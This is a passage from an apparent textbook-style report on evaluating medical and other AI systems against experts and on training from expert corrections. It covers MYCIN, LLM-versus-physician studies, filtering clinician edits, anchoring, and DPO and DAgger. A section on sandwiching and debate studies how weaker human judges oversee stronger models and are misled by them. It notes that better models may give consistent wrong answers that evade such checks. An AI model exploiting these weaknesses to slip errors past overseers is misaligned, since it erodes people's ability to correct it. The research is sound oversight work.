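Some cases have several acceptable answers, so researchers can't simply mark each answer right or wrong. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) developed an early method for handling such cases. MYCIN was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. An earlier evaluation of it had been hard to interpret, partly because the experts knew which advice came from the program and partly because they disagreed about the best treatment.

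For the new study, a physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN received a written summary of each case up to the start of treatment. Five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student received the same summaries and could consult any reference book for as long as they liked. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

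Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation for each case, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of ratings. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the resident scored 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN scored highest of the ten prescribers, but the best specialist was close behind, with 50 acceptable ratings to MYCIN's 52. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the student's low score may account for much of it, and it doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

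The laboratory eventually identified the cause of each infection, which provided a second way to score the prescriptions. MYCIN, three of the specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients chose drugs that would have worked in all ten cases. The student failed to cover a treatable infection in three cases.

The treating doctors had a perfect record on this measure, but only 57.5% of the ratings they received were acceptable. One likely reason is that they prescribed more drugs than needed. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Scoring only missed infections would have rewarded them for overprescribing. Yu and colleagues don't treat overprescribing as always wrong, because doctors can stop a drug once they know the cause, but extra drugs expose patients to side effects and further infections.

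The ratings also depended on who the judges were. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight judges. The other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Replacing one judge could have given either side a majority. Ten cases is also a very small sample. Yu and colleagues chose difficult, varied cases, and they stopped at ten because each judge had to work through every case and rate 100 prescriptions.

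Much of the design still looks good nearly half a century later, especially hiding the program's existence. Modern studies can also check whether hiding the source worked. Brodeur and colleagues asked their two raters to guess whether each diagnosis came from a person or an AI. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

### Estimating an expert's accuracy from few verified answers

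All these comparisons assume that researchers can measure how good the experts are. This is often difficult in everyday work, because few decisions get a verified answer. Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates from patterns of agreement, but it needs several people to judge the same cases, and a patient usually sees one doctor.

Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality*, use machine learning to combine the few verified answers with the much larger record of each expert's past decisions. They first circulated the method in 2021 as *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality*.

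A simplified calculation, not their algorithm, shows why old decisions without verified answers can help. Suppose 20 doctors have each made 2,000 yes-or-no decisions, 40 of which have a verified answer. One doctor was right in 34 of her 40, or 85%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 74% to 96%, so she could be mediocre or excellent.

The 20 doctors have 800 verified cases between them. The researchers train a model on 400 and test it on the other 400, where it is right 90% of the time. They then run the model on all 2,000 of the doctor's cases and find that it agrees with her on 78%. The model is now acting as an answer key with a known error rate of 10%, so the correction for faulty keys applies:

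estimated accuracy = (0.78 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.85.

The estimate hasn't moved, but its confidence interval is now about 82% to 88%, even after allowing for uncertainty about the model's own accuracy.

The calculation works only if the doctor and the model make errors independently, in which case both would be wrong on 1.5% of her cases. If both were wrong on 5%, they would agree on 85% of cases, and the formula would put her accuracy at 94%. The formula would be especially likely to overestimate her accuracy if the model were trained on her own decisions, including her mistakes. The verified cases also need to resemble the rest, and biopsied cases often don't.

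Saar-Tsechansky hopes that the published method will help experts assess themselves and help managers and regulators check their work, but she cautions that its accuracy may vary between settings (Gallaga, *Picking the Right Doctor*). A hospital would be wise to test it on doctors whose accuracy it already knows before using it to judge anyone.

### Recent comparisons of language models and physicians

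The most informative part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues used 76 real cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The model o1 and two senior physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case, using the information available at the time. Two other senior physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each physician contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

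| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was ahead at every point, but its lead over the better physician shrank from nine cases at triage to two at admission. Testing at only one of these points could have shown either a clear lead or almost a tie. Two physicians are also too few to represent emergency doctors in general, and their results differed by up to nine percentage points.

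The main objection to such studies is that they use only text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that written case summaries handicap physicians, who normally see and examine the patient, and that the conclusions are therefore scientifically invalid. That criticism is too strong for the emergency cases, which came from unedited hospital records, because reading a record and offering a second opinion is a real task. But someone had to examine the patient and decide what to write down before o1 could be given the record, so the study can't show that the model would do as well in the doctor's place.

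Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was restricted to text, and add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent the case is, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, made a similar point in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). He thought the model might be ready for use, but said that reaching a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect how ordinary medicine works. The model is already old, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

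In a second study, Jakob Kather and colleagues built MIRA, an AI agent that can question a patient, order tests and propose treatment inside a simulated records system. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA and the physicians worked through the same 311 emergency cases under identical conditions. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, four experienced specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed team of residents and specialists in 71.1%. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, MIRA matched or beat physicians on many, but not all, of the conditions tested.

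According to Nature Asia, another AI agent played the patient in these cases, and its answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. This gives the system and the experts the same information, but if a specialist asks a good question that the original doctors never asked, the notes contain no answer. The simulation may therefore undervalue skilled questioning, which experience is supposed to improve.

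The choice of doctors matters when comparing them with Microsoft's diagnostic system. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. But generalists would refer many such patients to a specialist, so the comparison is relevant where no specialist is available and much less so in a large hospital.

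Physicians have done better in some other recent studies. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, models received clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 patients. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, while the physicians' primary diagnosis matched it in 90.8%. The reference diagnosis also came from physicians, so shared habits may have increased the agreement, but they are unlikely to explain all of the nearly 26-point gap.

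Physicians were also better at using PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, to judge how far oesophageal cancer had spread. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* compared physicians with several language models on four tasks. For cancer in the lymph nodes of the chest, the physicians averaged 76% accuracy and the models 57%. The physicians also led by 17 points on nodes in the abdomen and by 19 on the overall lymph-node stage, but the gap on spread to distant organs was 3 points and not statistically significant. The model figures are averages over all the models tested. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the three lymph-node tasks, so the physicians' lead over it was smaller than these gaps.

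## Deciding which expert corrections to learn from

When an expert changes a system's recommendation, either the expert or the system may be wrong. In the invented table of 1,000 cases, an expert who changed every answer they disagreed with would fix 50 errors and replace 90 right answers with wrong ones. Developers who accepted all 140 changes would add 90 wrong labels to the training data.

The developers could instead send an independent adjudicator only the cases where the expert and the AI disagree. This shortcut inflates scores in a test, but it is a good way to choose training labels, even though it doesn't correct the errors that the expert and the AI share.

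Adjudication establishes who was right, but the developers also need to know why the two sides disagreed, because some corrections are right but still make bad training data.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose a system recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the doctor prescribes a different antibiotic. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Kind of correction | Why the doctor changed the drug | What the developers can do |
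|---|---|---|
| Verified error | The record listed a penicillin allergy and the system missed it | Train on the correction |
| Missing information | The patient mentioned an allergy that nobody had recorded | Add the allergy to the case before training on it, or leave the case out |
| Local or personal preference | Both drugs would work, but this hospital normally uses the other one | Keep it as a setting for that hospital |
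| Expert error | The doctor misread a laboratory report | Keep the system's answer |

When a doctor rightly changes a recommendation because of something missing from the patient's record, the missing information is easy to mistake for a system error. Suppose the system recommends amoxicillin for 100 patients with identical records, and 8 of them tell the doctor about an unrecorded allergy. The doctor changes the drug for those 8. Nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 92, so the system can't learn when to make the change. Training on these cases will make a system that produces a score slightly less confident about amoxicillin for everyone, and a system that writes text may start inventing allergies.

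The same problem arises in court. A judge may depart from the PSA's recommendation because the defendant has stable housing, which isn't one of the tool's nine inputs. Retraining the tool on the judge's decisions without adding housing to the inputs wouldn't teach it to recognise such cases.

Preferences can also be hard to identify. A hospital might avoid a drug because local bacteria resist it, or out of habit because a senior doctor has always disliked it. The edits would look the same, but only the resistance is medical information that the system lacked.

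### What to record with each correction

To sort corrections reliably, developers need to keep the original output, the evidence available at the time, the expert's reason and the later outcome, as well as the final answer.

Developers should save the system's version with the original output, because they may have fixed the problem by the time they review the correction. They should also save the evidence as it stood when the system gave its recommendation. If someone adds a new laboratory result to the record the next day, the system will appear to have ignored a result that didn't exist yet.

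Experts can explain a correction by choosing a reason from a short menu and adding a sentence if necessary. This takes time, and a tired doctor may choose whatever option comes first, so someone should check a sample of the reasons against the records. Asking immediately is best, since people may later invent a tidier explanation than their original reason.

The outcome can show whether the expert's choice worked, but it often can't show whether the system's choice would have failed. If a patient recovers on the antibiotic the expert chose, the one the system recommended might have worked as well. An adjudicator may still have to judge these cases without knowing how the patient did.

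Developers should also keep the recommendations that nobody changed. Without those recommendations, they can't calculate how often the system was right or check for errors that the experts accepted.

### Training on clinicians' edits

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied what happens when developers treat every edit as a correction. They began with 30,000 anonymised patient encounters from several American institutions. In each, an AI product had drafted a clinical note from a clinician's conversation with a patient, and a clinician had edited the draft.

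The researchers divided the changes into single-purpose edits and sorted each edit in three ways. An edit is clinical if it changes medical content, and non-clinical if it changes only things like wording or layout. It is grounded if the material the model received supports it, and ungrounded if not. It is global if most clinicians would make it, and personal if it reflects individual or local preference.

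These categories don't show whether the clinician was right. An ungrounded edit may contain a fact from an unrecorded conversation, or it may be a mistake. A grounded edit can also be wrong if it repeats an error in the earlier notes.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A language-model tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 encounters by hand and judged 80% to be true positives. Multiplying 57% by 80% gives 45.6%.

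Twenty encounters is a small sample for such a precise figure. The uncertainty in the 80% alone puts the final estimate anywhere from roughly 33% to 52%. The calculation also omits any ungrounded edits in notes the tagger failed to flag, which would raise the true figure. It is safer to conclude that such edits are common than to rely on the exact percentage.

#### The semi-synthetic dataset

The real edits weren't public, so the researchers built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They used 5,821 admissions, and the task for each was to summarise the patient's stay from the notes written before discharge.

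Three fairly small language models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the drafts. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then simulated a clinician's edits in two steps. It first changed the medical content to match the summary that a real clinician had written, and then changed the style to match.

Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced clinical training, checked 25 of the simulated edits and judged them all reasonable. They found that 21 matched the clinician's summary and that the other 4 didn't change any medical content.

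#### Results with and without filtering

The researchers fine-tuned each model by continuing its training on the edited versions of its own drafts. They compared training on all the edits with training on two filtered sets. One filter reversed clinical edits that the earlier notes didn't support. The stricter filter also reversed personal edits.

The table shows results for two of the models. The overlap score compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's, after removing any claims the notes didn't support. The accuracy score measures whether the summary is faithful to the notes.

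| Model and measure | Before training | All edits | Grounded edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, overlap (0–1) | 0.229 | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| Gemma, accuracy (1–5) | 2.32 | 2.14 | 3.16 |
| Qwen, overlap (0–1) | 0.253 | 0.380 | 0.371 |
| Qwen, accuracy (1–5) | 3.39 | 1.94 | 3.32 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the notes. The same happened with Llama, where overlap rose from 0.290 to 0.363 and accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A developer who measured only agreement with clinicians would have judged all three updates successful.

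Removing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap and avoided most of the loss of accuracy. Gemma even became more accurate than it was before training.

In a further experiment with Qwen, the researchers removed 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edits that the tagger had marked as ungrounded. Accuracy rose at every step, from 1.94 to 3.32, while overlap barely changed. Removing the last quarter raised accuracy by 0.60 points, compared with 0.77 for the first three quarters. An imperfect filter therefore still improves accuracy, but the ungrounded edits it misses may lower it considerably.

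Nurse practitioners also compared the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models' summaries for ten admissions. After training on all the edits, the fine-tuned model's summary was less well grounded in eight of the ten. With the grounded filter, it was less well grounded in one, equally good in six and better in three. With the stricter filter, it was worse in four, equally good in one and better in five.

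Poor sorting of edits probably hurt the stricter filter. The tagger's labels matched the experts' in 75% to 80% of cases on whether an edit was grounded, but in only 13 of 25 on whether it was personal or global, which is about what chance would produce. The experts also found this second question difficult, and were unanimous on only 16 of the 25 edits.

#### Limits of the study

The biggest limitation is that the same model, GPT-5.5, simulated the edits, tagged them and removed the unwanted ones. It may be better at recognising its own edits than a busy clinician's. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for the tagging and removal, accuracy was 2.68 for Gemma and 2.85 for Qwen. Both scores were still well above those from training on all the edits, but Qwen was about half a point below its original score.

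The database may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, which would make some supported edits look ungrounded. The study covers only one kind of document, so the size of the effect may differ for diagnoses or legal rulings.

Like training on the simulated edits, training on the clinicians' original summaries reduced accuracy, and all three models became less faithful to the notes. Clinicians often know things that aren't in the notes, whether they are editing a draft or writing from scratch.

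A filter like this may also restore an error if the notes list the wrong drug and a clinician corrects it from memory. Developers should keep the ungrounded edits in a separate file, because many edits adding the same kind of laboratory result are good evidence that the system needs access to those results.

### Anchoring on the system's answer

Experts also fail to make some corrections, partly because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and move too little from it. The judge in Dane County, for example, departed from the PSA's recommendation less often when shown it.

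Suppose the expert in the invented table sees the system's answers first and accepts half of those they would otherwise have rejected. They now make 70 corrections, 25 right and 45 wrong. The final answers are 89% accurate, which is better than the 87% the expert achieves alone, because the system is more accurate than the expert. But the developers learn about only 25 of the system's 90 errors, because the other 65 look like answers that an expert has approved.

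Researchers can measure how many errors experts let through by planting some. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience each scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the system's scores and explanations, rated their agreement with each one, and could revise their own scores.

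The researchers planted errors by changing some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not about the planted errors. They then excluded the planted errors that experts couldn't fairly be expected to identify from the video, which left 26 to analyse.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching an error means giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 55% of those four points off caught compared with 29% of those two points off.

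Even with a 10% false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong, because correct outputs usually far outnumber errors. If experts with these rates reviewed 1,000 answers from a system that was 91% accurate, they would flag about 40 of its 90 errors and 91 of its 910 correct answers. Only 30% of the flags would be real errors. If developers acted only when two experts flagged the same answer, and the experts erred independently, that share would rise to about 66%, but they would find only about 17 of the 90 errors.

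The catch rate might also be lower for the system's own errors. Every planted error was at least two points off, while only 6 of the 86 unaltered scores were more than one point from the reference answer. Smaller errors are harder to notice, though they also matter less.

#### Recognising an error without changing the score

The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the ratings with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. The planted errors therefore misled them directly in roughly 4% of these ratings. Committing to an answer before seeing the system's may have protected them, but the study can't establish this because it had no group that saw the system's answer first.

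Developers who collected only revised scores would have missed much of what the experts noticed. The agreement ratings were more informative, which is a good reason to let experts mark an answer as doubtful without having to replace it.

Where the scores were unaltered, seeing the system's output raised the experts' agreement with each other from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Dong, Lin and Lee treat this as evidence that the system helped the experts judge more consistently. That may be right, but the experts would also agree more if they anchored on the same scores, even where those scores were wrong.

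The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 points to 0.73. The reference answers came from one adjudicator who had seen the system's comments, so some of the improvement may be circular. Using only the experts' original unaided scores as the reference reduced the improvement from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. Since nobody rescored the videos without AI help, practice could explain some of the rest.

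The system detected at least one error that all 12 experts had missed. A video about meiosis, a form of cell division, put DNA copying in the wrong phase. The experts all initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Correcting the system with the experts' unaided scores here would have trained it to miss the error.

The best protection against anchoring is to have experts answer at least a sample of cases before they see the system's output. Developers can also plant errors in later reviews to see how carefully people are checking. They should do this only with old cases, since a planted error in a live recommendation could harm someone.

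### When the system knows more than the person correcting it

The meiosis example points to a harder problem. If a system knows more than the available experts, most of their corrections may be wrong.

Researchers study this problem with "sandwiching" experiments, an approach that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name comes from choosing a system whose ability lies between that of the people judging it and that of a more knowledgeable expert. The experiment has four steps:

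1. Collect questions with verified answers and hide those answers from the judges.
2. Choose judges who know less about the subject than the system does.
3. Let the judges evaluate the system's answers using the oversight method under test, such as questioning the system or reading arguments for both sides.
4. Score the judges' final answers against the verified ones.

Judges who score higher with the system than they did alone have gained something from it. To show that their corrections are worth having, they must also score higher than someone who accepts every answer the system gives.

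#### Questioning a system that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues made the second comparison in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

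The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting all the model's initial answers would have given them 75%.

The shortfall arose because the participants lost more by rejecting the model's good answers than they gained by rejecting its bad ones. The model's initial answer was wrong on 192 questions, and the participants got 72 of these right. It was right on 576 questions, but the participants did not get roughly 100 of those right.

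Participants contributed little even to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model's initial answer was wrong, but it gave the correct one during the conversation. In 40 others, the participants found contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both.

Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments did help when the model was wrong. This finding needs another test, but it makes sense that an argument for the other side would help someone who was about to accept a mistake.

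More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent up to about 20 minutes researching each one. They saw answers from GPT-4 that were again right 75% of the time. Those who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

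An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

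#### Debates between two systems

Debate is a more elaborate method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Across their experiments, 507 people each judged only one question. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one.

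Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one randomly assigned side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Having an opponent to point out errors seems to help.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The judges began below 50%, so if they had lost confidence in their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. After the debate they were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, which is too often to use their choices as labels without further checks. Combining several people's answers and giving some votes more weight did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

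Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges learned something they could apply to other questions.

Replacing the human judge with another AI model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could have been due to chance. An AI judge is much cheaper than a panel of specialists, but developers would need to test the judge they planned to use.

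Results also depend on what the judge can see. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), many experiments hide a passage from the judge, so debaters can help by revealing the relevant evidence. Gains over a single adviser have been smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding. A doctor who can already read the whole record may benefit less from a debate than these experiments suggest.

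The debate experiment also differs from ordinary decision support. Carro and colleagues gave each side of the argument to an equally capable system, so accepting the system's answer wasn't an option. A doctor usually sees one recommendation from a system with a good record. Debate would need to be more accurate than simply accepting that recommendation, and the experiment didn't test whether it is.

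Before developers train on corrections from people who know less than the system, they should run this test on a sample of similar cases with verified answers. If the system's original answers score higher than the corrected ones, training on all the corrections will probably make the system worse. Developers will also need to repeat the test as the system improves. Many of the successful participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues noticed that the model had contradicted itself, but a better model may give wrong answers that are consistent.

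## Updating the system with corrections and testing the result

Once developers have decided which corrections to trust, they can use them to change the system's rules, retrain it, or build a second program that checks its answers. There are five main methods:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule repair | Readable rules and stored cases with known answers | Changed or added rules | Experts can state the rule behind the decision |
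| Supervised fine-tuning | Corrected answers good enough to copy | A retrained model | There are many sound corrections of similar kinds |
| Preference training | Pairs of original and corrected answers | A retrained model | The correction is better, but isn't the only good answer |
| DAgger | An expert who can label the situations the system reaches | A larger training set and a retrained system | Each decision affects what the system faces next |
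| Separate corrector | Cases on which the system is known to be right or wrong | A filter that accepts or rejects answers | Nobody can retrain the system, or retraining is too risky |

### Rule repair against stored cases

In the early 1980s, Peter Politakis and Sholom Weiss of Rutgers University developed SEEK, a program that helped experts repair diagnostic rules for rheumatic diseases. It ran the rules on stored cases and found those where the rules' conclusion differed from the expert's. For each rule, it estimated how many errors the expert might fix by making the rule easier or harder to satisfy. It then suggested a change, such as requiring two minor symptoms instead of three. If the expert thought the change made medical sense, SEEK reran all the cases and showed which diagnoses had improved and which had got worse.

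This check is useful, but it tests each change on the same cases that prompted it. After many repairs, the rules may fit the quirks of those cases instead of the disease.

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules after struggling to maintain a growing system for interpreting thyroid tests. Their method adds exceptions to old rules and never edits the rules themselves. Each exception applies only where the old rule would have given its answer.

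Suppose a rule recommends amoxicillin for a chest infection, and an expert changes the drug for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The software shows the expert the earlier case that led to the rule and prompts them to choose a feature that distinguishes the two patients. The expert picks the allergy, and the software adds the exception and stores the new case with it. Recommendations for other infections can't change, because those cases never reach the amoxicillin rule.

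The expert can still pick the wrong feature. If the new patient is also older, an exception for people over 60 would fit both stored cases but be medically wrong. Experts may also have to add the same exception in several places.

### Corrections as reusable rules in the clinical-trial question study

A language model can now write such rules. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a system called FD-SCoPE on a table of 159 cancer trial records. Some questions need information that the table implies but doesn't list separately. For example, a clinician may ask which platinum drug a combination contained, when the record only describes the combination as a whole.

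FD-SCoPE selects the relevant trials with a database query, then works out the missing value for each, using a short program where possible. When an expert corrects the values, the language model tries to write a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are at least six distinct values, the system holds back 30% of them. It accepts the program only if the program matches at least 90% of the values used to write it and at least 90% of those held back. The system can then reuse the program for later questions of the same kind.

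The researchers split 1,500 questions into 299 for corrections and 1,201 for testing. They simulated the corrections by supplying the reference answers. The system used these to produce 24 programs and store 72 approved queries. The researchers froze both collections before the test.

| Result on the 1,201 held-out questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer table exactly right | 52.6% | 68.5% |
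| Every derived value right | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Individual derived values right | 84.6% | 92.6% |

The held-out questions could be about trials that also appeared in the corrections, so the system might have memorised some values. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. With corrections from all the trials, it was 91.9% on that half, so memorised values explain little of the improvement.

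Most of the gains came from a few of the 31 kinds of question. The score on dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while scores on 20 other kinds changed by less than one point.

On 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring kind of question. Across all the held-out questions, answers improved on 176 and got worse on 33, and at least 16 of those 33 must have come from this group. The rule may have been correct in the context where the system learned it, and a ripple-down exception would have applied only in that context.

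Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule. That is sensible, but the expert would also need to see where else the system might apply the rule.

Several features of the experiment favoured the system. The simulated corrections contained no mistakes, and the correct values came from fixed functions that a short program can reproduce. Doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment are rarely that simple. The test questions were also of the same 31 kinds as the corrected ones, and no clinician used the system. The results show that the system can keep and reuse good corrections, but the experiment did not test how well it would work with real corrections from a hospital.

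### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on cases paired with corrected answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce

loss = −log π(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the case, *y* is the corrected answer and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the model gives the right drug a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 80%, it is 0.22.

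The method copies everything in the corrected answer, including claims the model had no information to support. This is why clinicians' edits made summaries less faithful in the study by Jeong and colleagues until the researchers filtered the edits.

Training only on corrections can also teach a model to avoid recommendations that are usually right. Suppose a system recommends amoxicillin 1,000 times and adjudicators confirm that it was the wrong choice in 50 cases. A model trained on those 50 cases alone may learn to avoid the drug, even though it was the right choice in the other 950. Developers should include a sample of the correct recommendations in the training data.

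Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the corrections. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes this "catastrophic forgetting" as a particular danger for rare conditions and small patient groups. Developers can reduce it by retraining on some of the old cases, penalising large changes to the weights, or freezing important parts of the model.

### Preference training

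An expert correction supplies two answers to the same case, and preference training uses both. The best-known simple method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] ).

The terms are as follows:

- *x* is the case, *y*⁺ the corrected answer and *y*⁻ the system's original answer.
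- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training began.
- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the corrected answer has become since training began. The second does the same for the original answer.
- β controls how much the model has to change to satisfy the loss. A larger β keeps it closer to the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

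Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected answer and halves the original's. The difference between the logarithms is then log 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by β gives 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss is also 0.626 if the corrected answer becomes half as likely and the original answer an eighth as likely. The loss depends only on how much the corrected answer's probability changes relative to the original's, so training can make both answers less likely and a third answer, possibly worse than either, more likely. Developers should track the probability of the corrected answer, and can add the fine-tuning loss to keep that probability from falling.

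A model can also learn the wrong thing from pairs. If the experts' versions are usually shorter than the system's, the model may learn to write less. DPO works best when the two versions differ mainly in what was wrong, such as the drug or the dose.

### DAgger

Some systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. An AI agent that diagnoses patients may order a blood test, read the result and then choose a scan. If it learns only from records of expert decisions, those records contain few of the situations that follow its own mistakes, because the experts seldom made those mistakes.

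DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this problem. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published it in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train the system on examples of expert decisions.
2. Run the system and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and retrain.
5. Repeat, then choose the version that performs best on validation cases.

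Without this step, even a small error rate can lead to many mistakes. Suppose a system makes 20 decisions in a row, with a 1% chance of error at each one. If it always recovers after an error, it makes 0.2 errors on average. If its first error puts it in an unfamiliar situation where every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 2.0. In general, the worst-case number of errors grows with the square of the number of decisions. DAgger is designed to make it grow only in proportion to the number of decisions, provided that the expert can recover from the system's mistakes and the system can learn how.

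The method needs a lot of an expert's time, and experts may judge poorly when they enter midway through a case they would have handled differently. Letting a weak system treat patients just to see what situations its decisions lead to would be unethical, and those decisions would also alter the outcomes. Developers can use simulated patients instead, but the system may then learn to recover from situations that real patients never present.

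For software that reads one X-ray at a time, DAgger adds little. One reading doesn't change what appears on the next patient's X-ray.

### A separate corrector

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, leave the original classifier unchanged and build a second program that accepts or rejects its answers. They illustrate the method with photographs of broken pottery, but it could be applied to medical images in the same way:

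1. Run the classifier on labelled cases that played no part in its training.
2. For each answer it can give, such as "disease", separate the cases where that answer was right from those where it was wrong.
3. Score the cases with a formula chosen in advance, ideally one that gives wrong answers lower scores.
4. Set a threshold that catches a chosen share of the wrong answers, such as 90%, and reject any new answer that scores at or below it.

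The share caught on new cases may be lower, especially if the developers had few errors to work with. Call the chosen share Δ and the number of known errors *M*. For new cases from the same population, the probability of rejecting a wrong answer is at least the largest value of

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2*M*ε²))

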